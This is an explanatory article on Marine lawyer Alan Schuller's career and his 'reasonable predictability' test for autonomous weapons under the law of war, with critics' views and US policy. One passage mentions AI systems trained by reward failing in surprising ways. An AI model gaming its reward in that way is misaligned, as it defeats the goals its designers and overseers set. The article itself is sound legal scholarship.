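# Alan L. Schuller: Marine Corps lawyer and writer on AI weapons and the law of war

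## What did Alan Schuller do as a Marine officer and lawyer?

Alan L. Schuller is an American military lawyer who reached the rank of lieutenant colonel in the U.S. Marine Corps. He began as an artillery officer, became a judge advocate (a military officer who serves as a lawyer), and advised commanders on three deployments between 2010 and 2014. In 2017 and 2019 he published two law journal articles on when weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) can comply with the law of war. Both jobs are relevant to that subject because artillery officers direct fire at targets they often cannot see, and a commander's lawyer advises on whether an attack is lawful.

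The fullest account of Schuller's career is Georgetown Law's *Alan Schuller*, a short, undated biography that gives years only for his three deployments. *Lt. Col. Alan Schuller*, an even shorter biography on Just Security, an online forum for national security law, also mentions a fellowship at Georgetown's Center on National Security and the Law.

### From artillery to the courtroom

Moving from artillery to law is less unusual in the Marine Corps than it might sound because, unlike the other large American services, the Corps does not keep its lawyers in a separate legal corps. *Marine Corps Legal Support* (2025), the U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual on the subject, describes judge advocates as "unrestricted" officers, meaning that they can hold posts outside the law, including command. The Corps began sending line officers (officers eligible to command combat units) for legal training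 around 1910, and created a permanent legal specialty only in 1958. Neither biography makes clear how or when Schuller made the change.

As a judge advocate, Schuller worked as a prosecutor, a defense counsel and a unit commander. Prosecution and defense are standard work for a Marine lawyer, since courts-martial, the military's criminal trials, need lawyers on both sides. According to the manual, military justice occupies most of the legal community's people when units are at their home bases. His "unrestricted" status matters for the command role. A unit commander is responsible for a unit's discipline and readiness, and receives legal advice instead of giving it. Georgetown Law does not identify the unit, so it could have been either a legal unit or another kind.

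The Marine Corps had few judge advocates, the officers who serve as its lawyers. In *Statement of MajGen Vaughn A. Ary, USMC*, Ary (2011) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Corps had 508 on active duty. Ary was then the senior lawyer to the Commandant, who heads the Corps.

### Three deployments

In 2010 Schuller went to Afghanistan as staff judge advocate (SJA) for 3d Marine Aircraft Wing (Forward). An SJA is the senior legal adviser to a commander and the commander's staff. A Marine aircraft wing groups the jets, helicopters and other aircraft that support a large Marine force, and "(Forward)" marks the part of the wing sent overseas. In August of that year, the U.S. Marine Corps (2010) wrote that no central legal organization had formal authority over judge advocates in the operating forces, and that the commander alone decided how to organize and use them. An SJA in the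 field therefore worked for the commander and could consult other lawyers up and down the chain of command.

In 2013, Schuller deployed in support of U.S. Africa Command, the headquarters responsible for American military activity in most of Africa. He was again the SJA, this time for Special Purpose Marine Air-Ground Task Force – Crisis Response. A Marine air-ground task force puts ground troops, aircraft and logistics under one commander, and a "special purpose" one is built around a particular mission. This unit's mission was to react quickly to emergencies, such as a threat to an embassy.

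Schuller's third deployment, in 2014, was as SJA of the 24th Marine Expeditionary Unit. It supported operations under U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East and parts of Central and South Asia. An expeditionary unit is a smaller standing version of the same air-ground mix. It usually sails on Navy ships so that it can land troops or launch aircraft without a base ashore. As an indication of scale, *Faces of the Force* (Johnson, 2017) reports that about 5,000 Marines and sailors were in the force that deployed with the 24th to Europe and the Middle East later, in 2017.

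Schuller probably had fewer legal colleagues nearby in the last two posts than in the first. Under the 2025 manual, commanders normally get a full SJA office if they can convene general courts-martial, the most serious kind of military trial. Smaller commands generally rely on a superior commander's lawyer. Expeditionary units and special purpose task forces are exceptions because they face enough legal questions to justify their own full-time judge advocate.

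The manual divides an SJA's work into six areas: military justice, international and operational law, administrative law, civil law, legal assistance to individual Marines, and running legal offices. During operations, international and operational law takes priority. It covers the law of war, the rules of engagement (a command's orders on when its forces may use force) and agreements with host countries about the status of foreign troops. When military operations damage property or injure people, SJAs also advise commanders on claims for compensation and on solatia, small payments that express sympathy to a victim or a victim's family.

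Judge advocates give much of their advice before an operation begins. When a staff starts planning, the judge advocate sets out the broad legal limits, and the advice becomes more specific as the staff develops several possible courses of action. In the manual's example, a commander asks for two ways of inserting troops, one by ground and one by air, which may raise quite different legal issues in the same theater. The staff next tests each plan against what the enemy might do, and the lawyer updates the advice as new problems appear. When the commander chooses a plan, the lawyer generally has to explain why one option is legally preferable or why they are legally identical, not just call them all equally supportable. A judge advocate must also review all operational plans and rules of engagement for legal sufficiency.

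Judge advocates should understand tactics but not criticize them, and should advise only on whether the tactics are lawful and what legal and policy consequences might follow. Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with a judge advocate's independent legal advice to commanders, though the commander still makes the decision.

This doctrine dates from 2025, more than a decade after Schuller's deployments, so details may have differed. The general picture should still hold for that period, since the U.S. Marine Corps dates the demand for legal advice at every level of planning to the years after September 11, 2001. Neither biography describes any advice Schuller gave or any particular strike or operation he worked on, so it would be a mistake to read the later articles as a memoir of targeting decisions in Afghanistan.

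### Georgetown and the Missile Defense Agency

Schuller has an LL.M. (a graduate degree for people who already have a law degree) in national security law from Georgetown University Law Center. Schuller remained involved with the school after earning the degree and is listed by Georgetown Law on the Control Team for its annual National Security Crisis Law Simulation, in which participants handle the legal side of an invented national emergency. In exercises of this kind, the control team runs the scenario by introducing new events and responding to the players' decisions. The listing doesn't include Schuller's specific role or the years.

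The same biography is inconsistent about what Schuller did next. Its heading gives his job as "International Law Attorney, U.S. Department of Defense Missile Defense Agency", but its text describes him as "currently" an associate director of the Stockton Center, the international law research center at the Naval War College. The most likely explanation is that someone updated the heading but not the text.

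The biography seems to date from between 2017 and 2019, because it lists Schuller's 2017 article on autonomous weapons but not his 2019 one. This evidence is limited, since the list is introduced as a selection and may leave out the later article. The biography uses the name "Stockton Center for the Study of International Law", as Lewis (2017) did in *170914-N-RX668-042*, a Navy photograph caption from September 2017. The center's present page, the U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law*, has a shorter name. But Schuller's 2019 article also has the longer one, so the name doesn't narrow the range much further.

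The heading has no such clues. Schuller presumably took the Missile Defense Agency post after the Stockton Center post, but it is unknown when he started or whether he still holds it. The heading also omits his military rank, which would fit a civilian job after retirement from the Marines but doesn't prove he had one. Neither biography mentions a retirement.

Neither biography describes Schuller's duties at the agency. GW Law's *Michelle A. Poore* gives some sense of what international lawyers there handle. It profiles another former judge advocate who became an associate general counsel at the agency, and whose portfolio includes arms control, international agreements, national security law and export control. Schuller's portfolio may have been similar or quite different.

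### The rules on attacks and on new weapons

The articles deal with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. Many of its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though many of the same rules bind the country as customary law, which develops from the settled practice of states. In the 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller briefly sets out the core principles and cites both the Protocol and a study of customary law for most of them.

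Military necessity is the principle that permits a party to a conflict to attack targets that are indispensable for defeating the enemy, so long as no other rule forbids it. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage. A bridge can therefore be a lawful target when an armored column needs it but lose that status a month later.

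Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. The accompanying duty to take precautions, in Article 57, requires them to take active steps to find out what a target is before firing, and not knowing is no excuse if nobody tried to check. Schuller treats precautions as part of distinction, although many accounts list them separately. Distinction is hardest to apply on land, especially in cities or against an enemy who deliberately mixes with civilians. Schuller observed that most of the American military had faced such conflicts for well over a decade.

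Proportionality applies after a target has passed those tests. An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the commander expects beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Schuller illustrated the extremes with two examples. Almost anyone would consider it excessive to bomb an orphanage to kill one enemy soldier on its roof, but a ban on every attack that might kill a single civilian would guarantee defeat. Schuller thought reasonable people disagree about where the line falls between these extremes. Schuller's summary of the rule is slightly looser than the treaty, because it has "clearly excessive" where Article 51 has only "excessive".

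The last principle protects combatants. Article 35 forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, and armies may not use an otherwise lawful weapon in a way intended to cause it. All weapons cause suffering, so it counts as unnecessary only when it goes beyond what military victory requires. States sometimes ban a whole class of weapon by treaty, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind.

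These rules are mostly for people deciding whether to attack, while weapons reviews come earlier. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under Defense Department rules. In Schuller's account, the reviewing lawyer asks whether the weapon is illegal however it is used and, if not, whether a commander could reasonably use it in accordance with the law of war. A soldier could murder a civilian with an ordinary rifle, but the rifle still passes easily because the crime lies in how the soldier used it. Even after a weapon passes review, the commander still has to apply distinction, precautions and proportionality to each attack.

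That division of labor becomes harder to keep with an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone whose pilot picks each target and fires each missile from a distant base is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced the aircraft. Neither is software that only recommends targets to a person who then decides. A system with simple fixed rules and no machine learning can be one if it finds and fires on targets by itself.

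A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave it to the shooter to tell lawful targets from civilians, but an autonomous weapon's design determines some of how that is done. The reviewer therefore has to ask how the weapon will behave when nobody is there to check a particular target. Schuller expected AI weapons to be much less predictable in some respects than older ones, and argued that the lawyers who review them would need to understand how the software produces its results.

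## How did Schuller come to write about AI weapons at the Naval War College?

Schuller took up AI weapons as part of a research project at the Stockton Center, the international law institute of the U.S. Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Lawyers at the college had been arguing publicly about autonomous weapons since 2013, and Schuller was on the faculty by March 2016. Neither biography gives a personal reason for choosing the subject, so the project, which accounts for most of Schuller's writing, is the best explanation available.

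### The Stockton Center

The Naval War College educates officers in strategy and operations. Its Stockton Center is a department within the Center for Naval Warfare Studies, the college's research arm. It is named after Charles H. Stockton, a former president of the college who wrote the first code of the law of naval warfare.

The center's work is more practical than that of most law faculties. According to the U.S. Naval War College, its professors teach the law of armed conflict and the law of the sea, air, outer space and cyberspace, give legal support to wargames, and advise the fleet. The center is also the primary reviewer of the Navy's legal guide, the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations. Ideas developed there can therefore reach the people who write military rules fairly directly, though there is no evidence that Schuller's did.

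The center also publishes *International Law Studies*, which first appeared in 1895 and is the oldest international law periodical in the United States. The journal published Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2014, before Schuller wrote about autonomous weapons. Schuller published both of his AI articles elsewhere.

Civilian professors work at the center alongside officers from several services and countries, and Schuller was not its first Marine lawyer. Carsten's *International Law and Military Operations* (2008), a volume of the journal, lists five officers on the staff, from the Army, Navy, Coast Guard and Marine Corps. The Marine, Major Michael Carsten, edited the volume. Around Schuller's time, the staff included a Coast Guard commander who edited the journal, according to Lawfare's *Sean Fahey*, and a British Army lawyer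 named Maddocks, who was there from 2016 to 2018, according to the Federalist Society.

The group was still called the International Law Department in the 2008 volume, but the journal's 2014 volume already uses the older and longer of the Stockton Center's two names. The center probably grew out of the department, though their exact relationship is unclear.

### The argument over a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, working with a Harvard Law School clinic, published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) and would strip civilians of legal protection.

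The college's best-known contribution to the debate was a reply three months later by Michael Schmitt, who chaired its International Law Department. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch of confusing unlawful weapons with the unlawful use of lawful ones. Weapons reviews rely on the same distinction. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against enemy troops. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War were lawful weapons, but they were so inaccurate that firing them at cities was plainly illegal. Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert.

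Schmitt applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Even a system that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could be lawful in itself, because some battlefields contain no civilians. Schmitt's examples were a tank formation in remote desert and warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. This is a good answer to the claim that all autonomous weapons are illegal by nature, but it is much less help in a city, where Schmitt's argument relied on modern sensors and on software that did not yet exist.

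Schmitt also thought that critics overrated human judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. These cases show that people in the loop can make terrible mistakes, but not that machines would make fewer. In both cases, people were also acting on information from complex military systems.

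Schmitt thought a ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That claim depends on excluding defensive systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which he classed as autonomous but supervised by humans. Schmitt and Thurnher's longer article, *Out of the loop* (2013), drew partly on this reply and appeared in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which published Schuller four years later.

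In February 2014 the college held a two-day workshop on the law of autonomous weapons, organized jointly with a West Point law center, according to the University of Miami's *Professor Markus Wagner Participates in Workshop on Legal Implications* (2014). About four dozen people attended, including military personnel from five countries, academics and staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes IHL. In *Naval War College workshop mulls law & autonomous weapons/robot warriors*, Amann (2014) recalled a broad middle group between those who wanted a ban and those who wanted the technology to develop before anyone regulated it. This group worried about precautions in attack and about who could be punished for a robot's war crime, but leaned toward the view that existing law could be adequate if militaries took due care.

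The participants also discussed whether it was appropriate to talk about these machines as if they were human. Schuller later insisted that machines do not decide anything in the human sense. There is no sign that Schuller attended the workshop, and 2014 was also the year of the last deployment.

### From self-defense to autonomous weapons

Schuller seems to have had an earlier academic interest in when a state may strike first. Georgetown Law lists his article *Inimical Inceptions of Imminence*, in the *UCLA Journal of International Law and Foreign Affairs*, without a year. It comes before the 2017 article in the list, which is weak evidence that it is older.

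The "imminence" in the title is a long-standing problem. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves a right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but they disagree about how close the attack must be. The traditional test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over an 1837 raid. It requires the need to act to be so urgent that there is no time for deliberation. A missile can now arrive within minutes, so a state that waits for certainty may act too late. But too loose a test would let almost any aggressor claim self-defense.

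In the subtitle of his self-defense article, Schuller promises "a new approach" to the problem under the law of armed conflict. This is slightly unusual, since lawyers normally treat the decision to start using force as belonging to a separate body of law from the rules on how to fight. It is not clear from the title what the new approach was. The 2019 AI article doesn't cite the self-defense one and is about fighting a war that has already begun, though both subjects involve decisions made at great speed.

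The first dated evidence of Schuller working on autonomous weapons is from March 2016, when the ICRC held an expert meeting at Versoix, Switzerland, with representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) lists Schuller among the individual experts, separately from the four-person American government delegation, and notes that the views in Schuller's talk were personal. It gives Schuller's titles as military professor at the Stockton Center and fellow at Georgetown's Center on National Security and the Law. The title of associate director appears only in the undated biographies, so Schuller may have received it before or after the meeting.

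In the talk, Schuller announced that the Stockton Center had begun a year-long project linking international humanitarian law to the technology and military use of autonomous weapons. The project aimed to produce an objective report for researchers, policymakers and practitioners.

Schuller then told the audience to stop trying to define autonomous weapons as a group, because the technology was too varied and no legal threshold separated an "automated" weapon from an "autonomous" one. He thought it more useful to start from the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. He said lawyers should ask which parts of that loop people had handed to a computer, and whether the combination amounted to handing over the decision to kill. He argued that if a human specifies a narrow target and the machine finds and destroys exactly that target,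 the human selected it.

This fit awkwardly with the ICRC's working definition, which grouped all autonomous weapons together. The ICRC replied to similar criticism that its definition was deliberately broad and did not propose a ban. It wanted to include weapons already in service so that experts could learn from how militaries kept those within the law. The two approaches are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests, because a broad definition identifies which weapons to examine closely, and Schuller was trying to say what to look for in them.

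A participant asked how anyone could realistically assess a weapon's predictability during testing. One of the session's speakers conceded the difficulty and brought up the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where U.S. Marines had a split second to tell civilians from combatants. The speaker said it might never be possible to predict how a machine would handle that, though a machine could wait longer than a soldier before firing. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous in the summary, so it is not certain that this one was Schuller, the only Marine on the panel.

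By September 2017 the center had finished a project on autonomous weapons. Schuller wrote in a Just Security post, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, that a team of military and civilian professors had "recently completed" the project and that one part dealt with AI, machine learning and international humanitarian law. The post appeared by September 22, when the blog post *Letting Weapons Make The Decision to Kill* (2017) quoted it and named Schuller as its author.

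This was almost certainly the project announced at Versoix. The description of its AI portion also closely matches the subtitle of Schuller's 2017 article, *At the Crossroads of Control*, so the article was very likely Schuller's share of the work. In that article, Schuller proposed a legal test based on whether people can reasonably predict what a weapon will do. In a 2019 article, Schuller considered the narrower question of whether programmers can express the rules of war as numerical goals.

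The post comes closest to explaining why the subject mattered to Schuller. A bayonet carries out a soldier's decision directly, and a torpedo or cruise missile does so from farther away. But an unmanned submarine might spend months without human contact, learning on its own to identify targets better, and then attack a warship. Schuller wanted to know who would have made the decision to kill in that case.

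Schuller also had a military concern, which was that swarms of unmanned Chinese craft might overwhelm an American carrier group before a commander could approve each shot. The 2019 article opens with a similar warning that forces unable to act faster than a human will lose to a near-peer enemy. The reasons Schuller gives are about future wars, mostly at sea, and not about Afghanistan, though his background as an artillery officer who had advised commanders on three deployments may well have drawn him to these problems too.

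### Colleagues and computer scientists

Christopher Ford, an Army lawyer, was a military professor at the Stockton Center in the same period and also published an article on the subject in 2017, *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*. He thanked Schuller, Schmitt and the law professor Peter Margulies in it, among many others. Ford concluded that the existing law of armed conflict was sufficient for most types of weapon with autonomous technology. Like Schuller, he thought these weapons could not be judged lawful or unlawful as a class, because the answer depended on the system and how people used it. The two could have reached that view together, or either could have influenced the other.

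Ford's acknowledgments also suggest that the center's researchers consulted widely. Ford received feedback from the State Department, Navy research laboratories, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a military research center. Human Rights Watch also gave feedback, although Schmitt had attacked its call for a ban and Ford did not share its position. It is unknown how many of these meetings Schuller attended.

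Schuller's best-documented contact with AI researchers came later, in an interview with machine learning experts at OpenAI in San Francisco on January 26, 2018. The 2019 article cites the interview for the claim that, for at least the foreseeable future, people will have to give AI its goals in a numerically quantifiable form. Much of the article depends on that claim, but the footnote doesn't name or quote the experts, so readers cannot tell how firmly the experts held it or what exceptions they saw. The article also cites an OpenAI blog post on how AI systems trained by reward can fail in surprising ways.

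The interview took place after the 2017 article and the Just Security post, so it cannot have shaped the legal test Schuller had already proposed. But it fits the post's closing advice that lawyers need to learn to "speak AI" and computer scientists to speak IHL. The center later helped run a workshop with Harvard and the ICRC that took a similar approach. According to the U.S. Naval War College's *Legal tech experts look at impact of artificial intelligence on international law*, the workshop opened with "boot camps" that gave the technologists a primer on IHL and the lawyers a crash course in AI.

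## What legal test did Schuller propose for autonomous weapons, and did other lawyers accept it?

Schuller's test is whether people can reasonably predict that an autonomous weapon will be used in compliance with IHL. If they can, no human has to approve each attack. Schuller proposed this test in the 2017 article *At the Crossroads of Control* and restated it in the Just Security post and at the start of the 2019 article. Hua's *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) goes through the test with page references. The discussion below relies on the post, the 2019 article and Hua's account.

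The test's clearest supporter is Shin-Shin Hua, a lawyer affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, though Hua wanted a stricter version. Some other lawyers think international humanitarian law requires even less of humans than Schuller's test does, while others think a person must judge each attack.

### Functional delegation and reasonable predictability

Schuller started from the premise that judging whether a use of force is lawful is by definition a human task. He argued that people may therefore never "functionally delegate" the decision to kill to a computer. Schuller did not think computers decide anything. By functional delegation he meant people giving a weapon so much authority and capability that they no longer reasonably control whom it kills.

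Schuller argued that control over a weapon depends on being able to predict what it will do. In Schuller's view, people must ask before fielding a weapon how confidently they can predict which people and objects, or which classes of them, it will attack. If they cannot reasonably predict whether they can use it in accordance with IHL, the law forbids it. Schuller saw this as a rule for all weapons, not just those that use AI, and wrote in the Just Security post that any weapon without reasonably predictable effects is unlawful in itself because it is indiscriminate.

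That step is a little hasty, because a weapon's predictability depends on where and for how long people use it, as well as on its design. As in Schmitt's desert example, a weapon that would be unsuitable for a city may be lawful where there are no civilians. Schuller's test therefore makes more sense for a weapon in a particular role than for a weapon in general.

Schuller divided what people give a weapon into capabilities and authorities. Capabilities are physical and include the vehicle, its sensors, its weapons and how long it can loiter. Authorities come from the software, which might be a set of fixed rules or a neural network that keeps learning in the field. Schuller argued that legality depends on the exact combination of the two, not on the amount of either, so there is no level of autonomy at which weapons in general become illegal. A learning program might raise few problems on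 a ship's gun that can fire only at incoming missiles. On an armed aircraft that can roam over a populated region for a day, the same program could make it impossible to predict who will die.

According to Hua, Schuller chose "reasonably" predictable as the standard because near-certainty was unattainable, given the complexity of software and the confusion of battle, while a lower standard would let operators blame violations on a faulty computer. He also thought that states already understood a reasonableness standard and would not accept a higher one. These are good reasons for choosing the word, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether a weapon that misidentifies one target in fifty should pass. In the 2019 article, Schuller left policymakers and lawyers to settle the required level of performance together.

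### Where the machine takes over

Schuller returned to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to find the point at which people might hand over the decision to kill. Machines have long done much of the observing, and Schuller saw little legal difficulty in that. They also do much of the acting, as when a cruise missile flies itself to a target that a person has chosen.

The problem arises in the middle steps, orienting and deciding. To orient, a commander weighs intelligence estimates, sensor data and battlefield reports, relying heavily on experience to interpret them, and then decides on a course of action. As Hua reads Schuller, software that does this work takes over discretionary judgments about values, which weakens the link between a human decision and a death.

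If a drone's camera picks up a truck, orienting means working out whether the truck carries ammunition or a family, and who else is nearby. Deciding means choosing to attack, wait or leave it alone. If the commander orders the drone to attack only one model of tank inside a fixed area, a person has done most of the orienting and deciding before launch, but if the order is to stop the enemy's supplies, the drone has to do both. Schuller singled out "mission-type orders", which set a goal and leave the method to the subordinate, as a subject lawyers needed computer scientists' help to understand.

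### Why no one has to approve each attack

Hua finds four principles in the 2017 article for keeping autonomous weapons lawful, besides the ban on functional delegation:

- People can lawfully control a weapon through its programming alone.
- IHL does not require human approval shortly before lethal action.
- People must be able to predict the behavior that matters for IHL compliance, but not everything the weapon does.
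- Designers can limit how much destruction a weapon could cause, through both its hardware and its software.

Hua calls these principles "relatively anodyne", which seems fair. The first two are more permissions than safeguards, and only the last gives an engineer something to build. But the third is more useful than it looks. Schuller thought AI was militarily valuable partly because it could make unpredictable decisions faster than any human. The third principle would let a drone take a route nobody foresaw, as long as people could predict what it would attack.

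Schuller's main example for the second principle was the anti-tank mine. A mine may explode long after it is laid, without anyone approving the explosion, yet the law does not treat anti-tank mines as inherently indiscriminate. Schuller suggested that a future mine that could learn to recognize military targets better might be more lawful than today's.

The mine example shows that IHL allows a long gap between the human decision and the killing, but it is less reassuring about weapons that learn. A mine triggered by weight can destroy a bus as easily as a tank, so soldiers control it largely by choosing where to lay it. An autonomous aircraft doesn't stay where soldiers put it, and if it learns in the field, it may not behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it.

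### Meaningful human control

The main rival idea is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaigning organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but Hua lists its usual elements as predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about the target and setting, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and someone to hold responsible. Some lawyers treat it as a new principle of IHL and others as a guide to applying the existing rules.

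Schuller's test keeps the requirement of predictability but drops the requirement of timely intervention. In the version that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed in 2016, people have to make a legal judgment about every attack, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next by itself. They too were concerned about predictability, because the farther from the battlefield people make decisions, the less they understand it, until they can hardly predict the outcome. Schuller could accept human approval as one way to make a weapon predictable, but would not require it where programming was sufficient.

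The law professor Peter Margulies took a position in between. He would require that a weapon be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as cities with civilians, and that people be able to override it at any time. But nobody would have to intervene if the weapon could do the job at least as well as a person.

Even some lawyers who like the idea of human control find the phrase too vague. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook, a U.S. Air Force officer, calls the standard useless and potentially harmful without further refinement, and proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography would matter under Schuller's test too, since a weapon that searches a wide area for weeks is harder to predict than one that searches a small area for minutes.

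By 2023 Schuller's basic concern was widely shared, though others may not have taken it from Schuller. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that states and experts commonly agreed that IHL compliance becomes much harder when users cannot reasonably predict a weapon's effects. They still disagreed about whether a weapon could be prohibited for being unpredictable. SIPRI also reported disagreement about whether an attacker must have one specific target in mind or only a class of targets. Schuller assumed that a class was enough. If the attacker must have a specific target in mind, many weapons that pass Schuller's test are still unlawful.

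### Hua's two amendments

Hua preferred Schuller's test to the alternatives because it leaves room for weapons that might work better without human interference. The idea came from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strong moves that people had overlooked. A learning weapon might similarly choose a target that looks wrong to its supervisor, even though attacking it would harm fewer civilians.

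Hua illustrates this with a weapon that plans a strike expected to kill ten civilians, and a supervisor who switches to a target that seems more lawful. As printed, the example contradicts Hua's point, because striking the supervisor's target kills fewer than ten civilians. Hua presumably meant more than ten. The comparison with Go is also weak evidence about war, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play as many practice games as it needs.

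Hua's criticisms of Schuller are stronger. One is that Schuller considered how a weapon might behave unpredictably on a complex battlefield but neglected its relationship with the person supervising it. People tend to trust automated systems despite signs of a fault, and they may trust a sophisticated, opaque one even more. They may also override a system's good decision because it looks odd. Hua wants developers to test a weapon with many different operators in each battlefield scenario, just as they would vary the weather and terrain.

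Schuller's test concerns whether people will use a weapon lawfully, and an operator who trusts the weapon too much makes compliance less predictable. A reviewer could reject a weapon on that ground, but nothing in Schuller's four principles would prompt the reviewer to check for excessive trust.

Hua's other amendment would raise the standard. Compliance with IHL should be at least reasonably predictable and, where feasible, optimally predictable, meaning that the weapon should act in the way most likely to comply. Hua argues that this only applies existing law, which already requires attackers to take feasible precautions and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software might be able to compare every option, which a soldier under fire can't do, so more precautions become feasible. Since many learning systems already maximize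 some goal, Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little.

The legal half of this argument is persuasive. If no commander is present to choose the less harmful option, the duty to choose it must be part of the weapon's design, and Schuller's principles don't include that requirement. The technical half is much less convincing. A program can maximize only what it can measure, a problem Schuller took up in 2019. A weapon that maximized compliance alone would never fire, so someone would have to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, and lawyers have failed to agree on that.

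### Does the law require human judgment at all?

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, went further than Schuller in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), published in the Stockton Center's own journal. He was criticizing the general demand for human control, not Schuller's test. He argued that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to complete it, and that machines may one day do it as well as humans or better. Jensen wanted the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best that humans can manage.

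One objection is that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to refer to people. Jensen replied that the phrase covers far more than whoever pulls the trigger and includes those who order autonomous weapons into battle. At the conference that negotiated the treaty, the Swiss delegation complained that the wording might burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors, but most delegations wanted a single provision to cover every situation.

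This history counts against the claim that nobody would be accountable for an autonomous weapon. It gives less support to the idea that a machine may make the judgments, because the delegates were arguing about which humans would be responsible.

Schuller and Jensen agree that IHL does not require a human decision just before each attack. They disagree about whether people must make the decision to kill at all. Jensen's reasoning would allow, for example, a weapon sent to cut off enemy supplies that had never chosen an unlawful target in thousands of trials, even if nobody could predict whether it would hit a bridge, a depot or a column of trucks.

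Schuller's answer is unclear. People can predict that this weapon will comply with IHL, and Hua treats that as the whole test. But Schuller also asked whether a weapon would kill the "intended" people or classes of people, and in this case nobody intended anything that specific. The ban on functional delegation may therefore rule out some weapons that would comply with every other rule. I think this is the least settled part of Schuller's argument.

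### The case for human judgment in each attack

The ICRC holds the opposing view. In a 2019 position that Jensen quotes, it says that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgments, and that AI must be designed and used so that they can. In an earlier report on ethics, the ICRC asked for a close connection between the user's intent and what the weapon does "in a specific attack".

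The need for context is clearest with proportionality, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change within hours. Schuller's test partly addresses this, since a weapon fails if circumstances could change so much during a mission that people cannot foresee whether its attacks will be lawful. That would exclude many of the long missions in populated areas that worry the ICRC.

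But Schuller would accept a sound prediction made weeks earlier as human judgment about an attack, and the ICRC would not. Article 57's text doesn't clearly settle this, and states disagree too. In Jensen's survey, Greece and Germany say the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain, whose position is close to Schuller's, prefers safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use, and says direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable.

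The debate later moved from what the treaties require to whether being human matters in itself. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenged two kinds of objection: that machines will never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion, and that killing requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published both Schuller and Heller, ran a symposium on Heller's article that included *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a commentary whose title suggests that Heller trusted technology too much.

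Schuller's test deals well with the first objection. If machines can't comply with the law, people won't be able to predict that they will, and the weapons will fail the test without any special ban. The test doesn't answer the second objection, because making a machine more predictable doesn't make it capable of sacrifice.

Shany (2025) argues in *Programmed to Obey* that autonomous weapons could clash with the humanitarian ethos behind IHL even if they followed every rule. Human soldiers sometimes go beyond the rules. For example, a soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy, but some would hold their fire. Schuller's test addresses legal compliance, so someone could accept it completely and still think these weapons are wrong.

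### American policy and the 2026 argument over definitions

The U.S. Defense Department's position resembles Schuller's. In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the department's general counsel, said that the United States saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon manually. Ney called human control a useful means of applying the law of war, but not an end in itself.

The January 2023 version of the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in Schieman's essay on lethal autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like Schuller's test, this does not require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as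 "reasonable". Schuller's test differs by focusing on what people can foresee about a weapon instead of what they can do with it.

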